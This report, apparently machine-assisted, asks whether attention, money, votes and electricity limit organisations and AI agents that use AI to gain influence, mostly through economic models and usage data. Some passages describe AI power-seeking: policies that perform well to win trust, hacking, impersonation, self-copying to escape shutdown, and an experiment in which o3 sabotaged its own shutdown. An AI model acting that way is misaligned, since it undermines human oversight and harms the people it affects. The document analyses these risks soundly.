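# How far attention, money, votes and electric power limit organisations that use AI to gain influence

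## What influence-seeking means and how a resource can limit it

Influence-seeking is behaviour that expands an actor's ability to shape what others do, whatever the actor's final goal. A ministry that keeps adding to its staff and remit seeks influence, and so does a company that buys up its rivals. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, also apply the term to AI systems, and they worry about people who might use AI to gain influence. AI already does much of the office work involved cheaply, such as drafting speeches, analysing data and writing software. But an organisation also needs people's attention, money, votes and electric power to gain influence, and cheap office work does not automatically bring those. Whether a shortage of any of them would stop an organisation depends on the organisation and the kind of shortage.

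### Influence and power

This report uses "influence-seeking" as Christiano (2019) does in *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go badly wrong without one malicious system taking its makers by surprise. His examples of influence-seeking patterns are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread through a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back, and he fears that machine learning will produce more of them. Training tries out a huge number of policies (rules by which a system chooses its actions) and keeps those that score well. A policy that understood the world in some detail and aimed at influence would also score well, because good performance is how a system earns trust and a wider role. Its developers could not use the score alone to distinguish it from a policy that simply does the job.

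Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. It could happen often, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and few match the one the developers intended. But training changes policies gradually, so it may settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He expects influence-seeking systems to be useful at first, selling services and giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them.

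A Vox article on the essay described "influence" too narrowly, as sway over investors, engineers and members of Congress. Christiano replied in the comments that he counts control of the military as a central example of influence. He said he prefers the word to "power" because it is more specific and less likely to start an argument about what power is.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines power broadly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Examples include money, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Because these are useful for almost any objective, Carlsmith expects a capable planner to seek them by default, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Causing harm is not enough to count as power-seeking. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms,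 wrongly sends current only to town A. This harms town B, but the system has not tried to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan town A's supply better, or resisted people who tried to take control of the grid from it.

Some rudimentary experimental evidence comes from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith reads this as a simple case of resource acquisition, but grants that nobody knows how much planning it involved.

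Philosophers dispute the claim that agents with most possible goals would pursue power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that two recent critics, Gallow and Thorstad, find no satisfactory argument for it. His own formal analysis supports part of the claim. But he also proves that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the claim is of little use for predicting behaviour unless an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. The dispute matters mainly for AI agents, since we already know that companies, political campaigns and conspirators often want influence.

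Whether an actor pursues a resource depends partly on how hard it is to get. Carlsmith observes that most people do not try to found a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Scarcity can therefore deter an actor from even trying to get a resource.

Profit-seeking overlaps with influence-seeking, but its goal is only money. A firm that pays its earnings out to shareholders seeks profit, whereas a firm that spends them on lobbying, or sells at a loss so that customers come to depend on it, seeks influence. Wealth can also grow without giving its owners influence. Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources, and imagines investors whose shares keep rising while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they affect the world.

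Persuasion is only one way to gain influence. Carlsmith also lists payment, promises and coercion as ways an AI system might get people to work for it, so an actor that is bad at persuasion may still recruit people by paying them well.

Takeover, by contrast, is an outcome. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines it as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process, and he considers the case for its most radical forms speculative. An actor can seek and gain a good deal of influence without coming close to takeover. Bales also distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over need not be sinister; a basketball coach has it over a willing team. Money and electricity give their owner power-to, but turning that into power-over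 requires other people's cooperation or submission, and getting either is much of the difficulty. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

### Four kinds of actor

An AI company can gain influence simply because people rely on its products. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a hypothetical scenario in which people hand more and more decisions to AI tools owned by the top two AI companies. The companies' de facto influence grows as a result, without anyone plotting to increase it.

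A campaign or covert influence operation tries to change what people think or how they vote. Russia's intervention in the 2016 US election is a real example, and Carlsmith mentions it as a model for what an AI system might attempt.

A small group may want control of a state. Bales notes the possibility that some people could use AI systems to seize power and disempower everyone else. Such a group might not need to win an election.

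AI agents may also act for themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law could hold AI agents liable, imagines a swarm of AI systems that jointly try to run a profitable vending machine. They need their existing stock, money to buy more, and above all computing power, without which an agent cannot do anything. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when they asked it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down, so the result depends heavily on wording. The experiment shows that a system may act to keep running, but not that it would go on to gather money or followers.

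The same resource can matter very differently to these actors. Electricity limits how many data centres an AI company can run, but a shortage may only slightly raise the bill of a covert operation that rents AI models. A national surplus of power would not help an AI agent if someone switched off the particular machines it runs on. A candidate needs votes to take office, while an AI company can grow for years without winning any.

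### When a limit binds

Every actor is short of many things, but most of these shortages make no difference at a given moment. A constraint is binding if loosening it would immediately let the actor achieve more.

Suppose that a bakery has one oven, which bakes 200 loaves a day. It has flour for 500 loaves a day and customers who would buy 400. More flour would leave the bakery exactly where it was, because the oven sets output. A second oven would add 200 loaves a day. After that a third oven would be useless, since the bakery would have run out of customers, and customers would have become the binding constraint. The flour was finite all along, but the bakery never reached the limit of it. (Economists generalise the point to whole economies: where inputs cannot easily replace one another, the scarce ones cap output.)

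*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formal version of half of this. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an actor now, $\Pi_2$ the larger set open to it with more of some resource, and $V(\pi)$ the expected value of plan $\pi$ by the actor's own lights. Then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where "sup" stands for the best value that the plans in a set can reach or approach. Extra options cannot lower the best attainable value, but they need not raise it. In these terms the old limit was binding if the left side is strictly larger, and was not binding if the two sides are equal. The result assumes that the old options stay open at no extra cost and that the world otherwise stays the same. In practice acquiring a resource takes time and may provoke a response. A company that buys up a region's spare electricity, for example, may find that it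 has also acquired an angry regulator.

Development economists have long looked for the binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments should stop working through long lists of reforms and find the few limits that actually hold back their own country's growth. Their method is a decision tree. An analyst first asks whether investment is low because returns are poor, because investors cannot keep the returns, or because finance is hard to get, and then looks for the cause behind the answer.

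Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply the method to education and show what happens when a country expands something that was not the main obstacle. They compare Ghana, Thailand, Mexico and France. Thailand made the least progress in years of schooling, and by 2005 had only reached Ghana's 2000 level. Yet income per head boomed in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana. Four countries are too few to prove much, and Santos and Hani add that years in a classroom were a poor measure of skill, because much of the new schooling taught very little. In six of ten developing countries in one study, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. The number of messages a campaign sends is a similarly poor measure of its reach.

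Santos and Hani stress that skills limit growth only where they are scarcer than the other things growth requires. Looking at one resource alone therefore cannot show whether it limits growth.

### Caps, delays and higher prices

Four tests help to show what kind of limit a resource sets. The bakery's search for a second oven illustrates them.

| Test | Question | The second oven |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | How much of the resource exists? | The kitchen has room for two ovens |
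| Price | What does one more unit cost? | $30,000 |
| Delay | How long does it take to get? | Six weeks |
| Way round | Can the actor do without it? | A neighbour might rent out an oven at night |

A limit caps an actor when the actor cannot get past a certain level, however much it pays or however long it waits. If the kitchen had room for only one oven and no neighbour would help, the bakery would stay at 200 loaves a day.

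A delay limits the bakery less, and only for a while. If the bakery goes six weeks without the second oven, it sells 8,400 fewer loaves, but afterwards it produces as much as if it had always had the oven.

A higher price may not reduce output at all. If the bakery earns $1 on each loaf, a $30,000 oven pays for itself in 150 days of extra baking. At $60,000 it takes 300 days. The bakery makes less money, but it still buys the oven and bakes the same number of loaves.

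These categories can overlap, depending on the actor's situation. A price becomes a cap for a buyer who cannot raise the money. A delay becomes a cap for anyone whose deadline falls before it ends. For example, a bakery that wants a second oven for a festival in four weeks cannot use one that arrives later. This is a large part of why the same shortage can stop one actor and only inconvenience another. Anything that arrives after polling day is worthless to a political campaign. An AI company can usually wait a year for a power line, though it loses some ground to rivals, while an AI agent that expects its operators to replace it next month has hardly any time to wait.

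### Gatekeepers

A resource can be plentiful but still hard to obtain. Santos and Hani distinguish this problem from a shortage: a country can have enough skilled people while licensing rules, or laws that reserve certain jobs for nationals, keep firms from hiring them. In such cases, access depends on a gatekeeper, a person or body whose consent an actor needs to obtain a resource.

Other people or organisations can refuse access to each of the four resources. A platform decides which accounts and advertisements to carry, and users decide whether to look at them. Investors can decline a deal, and voters can choose somebody else or stay at home. A data centre that wants power from the public grid needs the utility to agree to connect it. Money often helps to win consent, but they can all still refuse a wealthy actor. *How to Count AIs* treats permission as a resource in its own right, with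 examples including private investments that only accredited investors may buy and licences to operate heavy machinery.

A refusal hurts an organisation more when it has fewer alternatives. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises Pfeffer and Salancik's 1978 theory that organisations come to depend on outside providers when doing the job themselves would be slow or expensive. A start-up that one investor turns down can go to another, but a company refused by its local utility has fewer options unless it can generate its own power.

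Some actors will try to use a resource without its owner's permission. Carlsmith's list of what a power-seeking AI system might do includes theft, hacking, impersonating humans and hiding behind a shell company. Whether this works depends on who is watching. A laboratory that notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down. A system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to stop, and no single owner could deny it the use of all of them.

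Gatekeepers may also agree too readily. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far cleverer than people. The chimpanzees would seize power if they could, but they will design vaccines or plan a senate race for the right rewards. He expects that many people would use them despite the danger, because those who refused would lose to rivals who didn't. Consent given under such pressure is a weak limit. The example also fits Christiano's expectation that influence-seeking systems would begin by making themselves useful.

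The four resources differ most in whether anyone can make more of them. Attention and votes are fixed for each person, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day and each voter has one vote in an ordinary election. AI can ease an organisation's shortage of its own attention, for instance by summarising long documents for its managers, but it cannot give more hours to the people the organisation wants to reach. An actor that gains more of people's time or votes therefore mostly takes them from other actors. The supply of money and electricity can grow, because customers may spend more as an economy expands and power companies can build new plants. An actor that wants more of either need not always take it from others, though it may have to pay more or wait.

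## Why cheap AI labour leaves other resources as the limit

When one input to a product becomes very cheap, output soon depends on the inputs that are still scarce. This gives economists who study automation a reason to doubt that an organisation could gain almost unlimited influence by using AI to do its office work cheaply.

### The bottleneck argument

Applied to influence, the argument runs as follows:

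1. An actor needs several inputs to gain influence: thinking and writing, other people's attention, money, and in some cases votes or a large supply of electricity.
2. AI makes thinking and writing much cheaper.
3. The other inputs do not become plentiful at the same rate.
4. Extra thinking and writing is a poor replacement for the other inputs.
5. Therefore the other inputs come to limit how much influence the actor can gain.

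Suppose a candidate for a town council can afford to print and deliver 5,000 leaflets. AI lets her write a different text for every household, and each may be a little better than the one she would have written herself. But her budget still limits her to 5,000 leaflets, and most households will throw theirs away.

Few people would dispute that influence takes several inputs. AI labour has clearly become cheap, though it still needs computers that somebody has to buy and power. The claim that AI labour is a poor substitute for the other inputs is harder to check, and the conclusion that those inputs become the limit depends on it. If a candidate could make up for a small print run by thinking harder about her message, for example, the size of the print run would hardly matter.

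### Weak links in economic growth

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity grows quickly often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A farmer with a combine harvester produces far more grain than his great-grandfather did, so grain is cheap and people spend little of their income on it. A haircut still takes about as long as it ever did, so haircuts have become relatively expensive.

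Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this observation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They model the economy as a set of tasks that all contribute to output and cannot easily replace one another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually people do almost none of the tasks, yet they still earn about two-thirds of all income, because machine work is so cheap and the economy still needs the tasks that people do.

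By the same logic, cheap AI labour should make attention and votes more valuable to an organisation that wants influence. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adopts the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck, which covers this effect. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. People who control a bottleneck can therefore expect better and better offers for it.

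Charles Jones, who co-developed the AI growth model, has since extended the idea under the name "weak links". The image comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one.

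Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, includes some rough, purely illustrative calculations. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if all of it became free, the economy would grow somewhat but not enormously. In another of Jones's calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%.

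*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates future economic growth with a model fitted to US data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. The paper is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

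A bottleneck can also disappear if machines learn to do the scarce task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines still did only the tasks they did that year. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one reason machines take on new tasks. When tasks complement one another, firms put more capital into the tasks where machines have the least data, which produces more data on those tasks and helps machines improve at them. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

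This objection is strong where the scarce input is human work. A campaign that lacks telephone canvassers may be able to use AI callers instead. But AI cannot cast the votes it needs, and having AI systems watch its videos would not help it either. The economic models therefore probably understate how long attention and votes will stay scarce, and may overstate how long lobbyists and fundraisers will, since AI could partly take over their work.

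### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to some other resource, an actor that wants to keep its costs down will use about $\sigma$% more AI labour per unit of that resource. Let $A$ be the amount of AI labour, $R$ the amount of the other resource and $Y$ the output, which here is influence. If the two inputs have equal weight, then

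$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the exponents break down, and the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{AR}$.

Suppose that both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and that only AI labour grows. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{A} + \frac{0.5}{R}}.$$

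With ten times the AI labour, output is $1/(0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82$. With a hundred times as much, it is $1/(0.005 + 0.5) = 1.98$. However much AI labour the actor adds, the second term in the denominator stays at 0.5, so output never reaches 2.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the AI labour | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

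The elasticity also determines what the actor should get next. Suppose it has a hundred times its original AI labour and can double the other resource. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling that resource raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, so it is clearly what limits output. At an elasticity of 2, output rises by only about 8%, from 30.25 to 32.57, and the actor may do better to buy more AI.

An elasticity below 1 always produces a ceiling, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. With equal weights, it is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3, about 5 at 0.7, and 512 at 0.9. An actor with a ceiling of 512 would probably reach some other limit first.

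The gain from AI labour also depends on how much labour an organisation starts with. If an organisation has plenty of the other resource but very few staff, with $A$ at 0.1 and $R$ at 1, its output at an elasticity of 0.5 is only 0.18. A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises that output tenfold, to 1.82, whereas the same increase would less than double the output of an organisation that started with both inputs at 1. Cheap AI labour should therefore most help understaffed organisations, such as a wealthy but tiny pressure group or a covert operation with few speakers of its target's language.

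### What would show which case holds

For the economy as a whole, the evidence suggests an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They cite a review of many studies that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They also report that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is the expected result if computers are poor substitutes for other inputs, because their price then falls faster than their use grows.

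These figures do not directly measure influence. The closest evidence is about AI research, which matters because AI companies could use AI labour to build better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible limits on this research, including human labour and the computing power needed to run experiments and to train and operate models. If AI labour could replace extra computing power, an AI company's progress would depend much less on its supply of chips and electricity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but it leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether AI labour could replace that computing power.

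Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024 to see how far each company shifted towards computing power as it became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted a great deal, which gave an elasticity of 2.58 and made staff and computing power look like good substitutes.

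Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments on models almost as large as the best ones, rather than computing power as such. Those models had grown so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If so, AI labour alone could not set off an explosion in the quality of AI software unless each discovery made the next one much easier, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

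Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations, and the data are poor. For example, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that in every year, every company used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. Better data would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the answer also depends on what one counts as the input.

If a researcher measures a campaign's reach by the number of posts it publishes, AI labour will seem an excellent substitute for almost everything else, but it may prove a poor one if she counts the people who read the posts. A useful study would count readers, donations or changed votes separately for each kind of actor, and would establish what each actor was short of to begin with.

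A simpler test is to see how campaigns change their budgets when AI makes writing and analysis cheaper. If a campaign spends a smaller share of its money on that work and a larger share on advertising, that suggests an elasticity below 1. If it cuts advertising to buy more AI work, the elasticity is probably above 1. The test can mislead because campaigns may misjudge what works or follow fashion.

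### When one actor takes most of a fixed total

Even if attention and votes stay scarce, one actor may get most of them. A single media company, for example, can fill a large part of a country's waking hours. This is the main objection to the bottleneck argument as a source of reassurance. The argument limits the total, whereas influence often depends on an actor's share. (Where the total itself can grow, as with money, an actor could in principle even outgrow the rest of the economy.)

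Economists call a competition for a fixed prize a contest if what counts is effort relative to rivals. In the best-known formula, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, an actor that puts in effort $x$ against a rival's effort $y$ wins the share

$$\frac{x}{x+y}.$$

If two rivals each put in 1 unit of effort, each gets 50%. An actor that puts in ten times its rival's effort gets $10/11$, or 91%. Returns diminish, so doubling its effort from 10 to 20 raises this only to 95%. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on such games, describes the formula as well suited to competition between firms in a market, where a loser still keeps some customers.

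Other contests reward a lead more or less strongly. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) discusses a version that raises each side's effort to a power before comparing them. A side that makes ten times its rival's effort wins 99% with a power of 2, but only 76% with a power of 0.5, which might describe guerrilla marketing. In an election for a single office, a candidate who leads by one vote wins everything.

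In the contest formula, ten times the AI labour does not produce ten times the effort if effort also takes other resources. Suppose two rivals have equal amounts of everything else, and the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and other resources is 0.5. An actor with ten times its rival's AI labour then puts in 1.82 times the effort and wins 65%, rather than the 91% it would win if effort depended on AI labour alone. Even unlimited AI labour would raise its share only to 67%. Scarcity of other resources therefore weakens a lead in AI, but 65% of a country's attention would still be a great deal.

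If the rival obtains the same AI, however, the share returns to 50%, whatever the elasticity. Both sides then do more work than before but neither gains on the other, a common complaint about campaign spending. In this example, the rival's access to AI restrains the leader more than scarcity does.

This restraint works only if rivals can get comparable AI and respond in time. Getting it is easier when anyone can rent the best models than when a company keeps them for its own use. Timing matters because a party that catches up a week after the election has already lost. Whitfill and Wu quote the chief executive of Anthropic, who argued that a temporary lead could become durable because AI can help to build better AI. Competition between well-equipped rivals also does not protect anyone else. If two actors each put in an effort of 10 and a third, without AI, puts in 1, the third gets less than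 5%.

Jones also worries that weak links, which slow down the benefits of AI, may speed up the harm, because the effects of damaging a single link can be severe. A person who uses AI to hack the financial system does not need to excel at everything a bank does. Bottlenecks therefore do little to limit an actor that seeks influence by threatening to break things. Such an actor would need enough capability to do the damage and people who believe the threat, but it might need no votes and few customers.

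### Exchanging one resource for another

An actor that is short of one resource may be able to exchange another for it. Money buys attention through advertising, and attention brings in money when a popular channel sells advertisements or a well-known politician asks for donations. An AI company can sell AI labour and spend the proceeds on electricity. An actor that can make such exchanges can pay for more of a scarce resource, which hurts a rich actor much less than a cap on that resource would.

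The exchange often runs in a loop. A campaign might spend $100 on advertisements asking for donations, get $80 back, spend that on more advertisements, get $64 back, and so on. The original $100 would buy $500 worth of advertising in all before the money ran out. If better AI-written appeals raised the return from $80 to $90 per $100 spent, the total would double to $1,000. Small improvements can therefore matter a lot to an organisation whose advertisements almost pay for themselves. If every $100 brought in $120, the campaign could grow without outside funds, though not forever, because the keenest donors tend to give early and later advertisements reach people who are less interested.

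Some exchanges are illegal. Money may not buy votes, for instance, or a judge's verdict. The political philosopher Michael Walzer discussed these "blocked exchanges" in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He also described how the United States let men drafted during the Civil War pay $300 to stay at home, which caused much anger. Walzer objected less to some people being richer than others than to their wealth giving them command over everything else. He thought a society could tolerate considerable inequality in money if money did not also buy office, justice and exemption from public duties.

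Where buying votes is banned, a campaign can still spend money on advertisements and hope that they persuade people, but voters can watch an advertisement and vote for the other candidate. The secret ballot strengthens the ban because a buyer cannot easily check how the seller voted. An AI company with a reputation to protect will usually respect the ban. A covert operation may be willing to break the law, but it would still have to approach thousands of strangers without any of them reporting it.

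In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and trade, military power from organised force, and political power from the state's authority over a territory. Each can help an actor obtain the others, but different actors often hold them. A rich manufacturer may have no say over the police, and a senior official may be unknown to the public and earn a modest salary.

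Attention mainly supports ideological power; money and electricity support economic power; and votes give access to political power. An AI company that dominated its market would have great economic power, but this alone would not let it pass laws or command troops. Its wider influence would depend on whether it could use its money to gain the other kinds of power, and on whether voters, officials and soldiers cooperated.

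None of the four resources corresponds directly to military power, which can give an actor control of a state without an election. In the past, turning money into military power meant paying many soldiers, who could still refuse an order or change sides. If AI-controlled weapons could do the soldiers' work, a small group with enough money might need the cooperation of far fewer people.

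## Attention and the cost of reaching people

Attention here means the time people spend taking something in. An organisation that wants to persuade, recruit or sell needs people's attention first, unless it can rely on force or on a few insiders. Using AI to write more messages does not increase the total attention available.

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce because rabbits eat lettuce, and information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it.

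Simon added that the recipient bears most of the cost. He told his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. For example, a newspaper would cost a reader $19 if she paid $4 for it, spent 45 minutes reading it and valued her time at $20 an hour. Her time accounts for $15 of that, so if AI let the publisher give the paper away, her total cost would fall by only about a fifth.

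### Publication, exposure, engagement and trust

Publication means making a message available, and exposure means a person receives it. Engagement is a visible response, such as a reply, share or like. Trust is a willingness to rely on the message or its source. If a council candidate delivers 5,000 leaflets and 1,000 householders read theirs, she has published her message 5,000 times and has 1,000 exposures. Perhaps 20 of those householders will then phone her. Their calls are engagement, but some will be complaints, so they don't all show trust.

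Software can fake engagement with content that nobody has seen or heard. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), a press release from the music-streaming company, reports that up to 85% of plays of wholly AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters inflate play counts to collect royalties. An operation that uses such counts to measure its audience may believe it is reaching people when nobody is listening or watching.

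### How many hours there are

Interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) phoned about 6,100 people and asked what they had done the day before. In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over had an average of 5.2 hours of leisure a day and spent half of it watching television. They read for an average of 16 minutes a day, according to the Bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). At 240 words a minute, they would read fewer than 4,000 words in that time, and an AI model can write that many in a minute or two.

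People change these habits slowly. Between 2015 and 2025, the time Americans spent on games and leisure computer use, including social media, rose by 12 minutes a day, while time spent socialising fell by 6 minutes. According to a trade body cited in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*, video has taken up more than half of Americans' leisure time for four years running.

The market research firm PQ Media, which uses a broader measure, estimates that the average person worldwide spent 8.24 hours a day with media in 2025, up from 7.62 in 2020 (HispanicAd, *Global Media Usage Up 0.3% in ’25*, 2026). It puts Americans above 11 hours, over twice their leisure time. Much of the difference probably comes from people who use media while doing something else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only a person's main activity, so it records listening to the radio while cooking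 as cooking.

The time people spend with media worldwide rose by 37 minutes, or 8%, over five years, but by only about a minute and a half in 2025. PQ Media attributes the small rise in 2025 to the lack of big sporting events and elections that year, and says AI has so far had only a minor effect on media time.

In a country of 100 million adults with American habits, leisure adds up to 520 million hours a day. An organisation that wanted five minutes a day from every adult would need 8.3 million hours, or 1.6% of the total. Few campaigns could get that much, so the total amount of leisure time rarely limits them. But people already use those hours for other things, and an organisation has to persuade or pay them to give some up.

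### What attention costs

Advertisers usually pay for online attention per thousand views, at rates ranging from a few dollars for a banner on an ordinary website to tens of dollars for an audience that is hard to reach. At an illustrative $10 per thousand, showing one advertisement once to each of 100 million adults costs $1 million. If each person watches for 15 seconds, a thousand views amount to about 4.2 hours of attention, at $2.40 an hour. At that rate, an hour of attention from each of the 100 million adults would cost $240 million. These figures understate the cost of actual attention, since a platform may count a view when the person has looked away.

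AI barely changes these sums for a large campaign. Suppose a writer charges $300 for an advertisement and AI writes an equally good one for nothing. A campaign that buys a million views for $10,000 saves 3% of its total costs by using AI, while one that buys 10,000 views for $100 saves 75%. Cheap writing therefore helps most with small audiences. It makes sense to write a separate appeal for the beekeepers of one county when writing costs nothing, but not when it costs $300.

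AI may also help an advertiser find the right people. If only one viewer in ten could be interested, an advertiser who reaches just those people gets the same result for a tenth of the money. This advantage shrinks as rivals adopt the same tools, because platforms generally sell advertising space by auction. If every advertiser spends less on writing and wastes fewer views, each can afford to bid more for the same space, which raises its price.

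Organisations also cannot buy advertisements in media that carry none. People spent 52.7% of their media time on media with advertisements in 2025, down from 55.5% in 2020, and the share is less than half in the United States. An organisation can try to reach people in the rest of that time by paying programme makers or producing something people want to watch, but both are slower and less certain than buying an advertisement.

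### Whether people see what AI makes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or revised. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. The estimates come from running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and correcting for the detectors' errors.

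Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a share of only 10% among English-language pages in July 2026. They used a single detector and did not correct for its mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. But both studies count pages, so a page that nobody opens counts as much as the front page of a newspaper.

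Links between sites give a rough idea of where readers go, though they don't measure readership directly. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, which include those of dog walkers and hair salons. It was less common on the most-linked sites, such as the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, but still appeared on 11.6% of pages. The gap remained when they compared pages of similar length, language and type of site.

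Search results offer more direct evidence. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by a marketing agency, estimates that AI has written about half of new English-language articles since early 2025. Yet AI wrote only 14% of the articles on the first two pages of Google's results in June 2025, and 7% of those in first place, according to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*

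This comparison exaggerates the difference, because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT existed. In a fairer test, Graphite took searches that returned both kinds of article, picked one of each at random, and found that the human-written one tended to rank higher. But that may be because the human-written articles were older or had more links. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic but did not measure it.

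The contrast is sharpest in music. On peak days in June 2026, wholly AI-made tracks made up more than half of the new music that Deezer received, but they account for only 1–3% of plays. If the 2025 fraud rate still holds, genuine plays of these tracks are less than 0.5% of all plays. Deezer attributes the low share of plays to keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Old favourites must also take up much of people's listening, so any new track starts at a disadvantage. Poor quality is unlikely to be the main reason, because 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey Deezer commissioned could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

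Some AI content reaches huge audiences. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, found that the deepfakes in its sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. But the researchers had view counts for only 59 posts, and they found posts through keyword searches, which may favour popular ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which compares kinds of misinformation on social media, found that AI-generated images were 56% more common among the most popular 1% of image posts than among image posts generally. AI-generated videos were 25% more common among the most popular videos than among videos generally.

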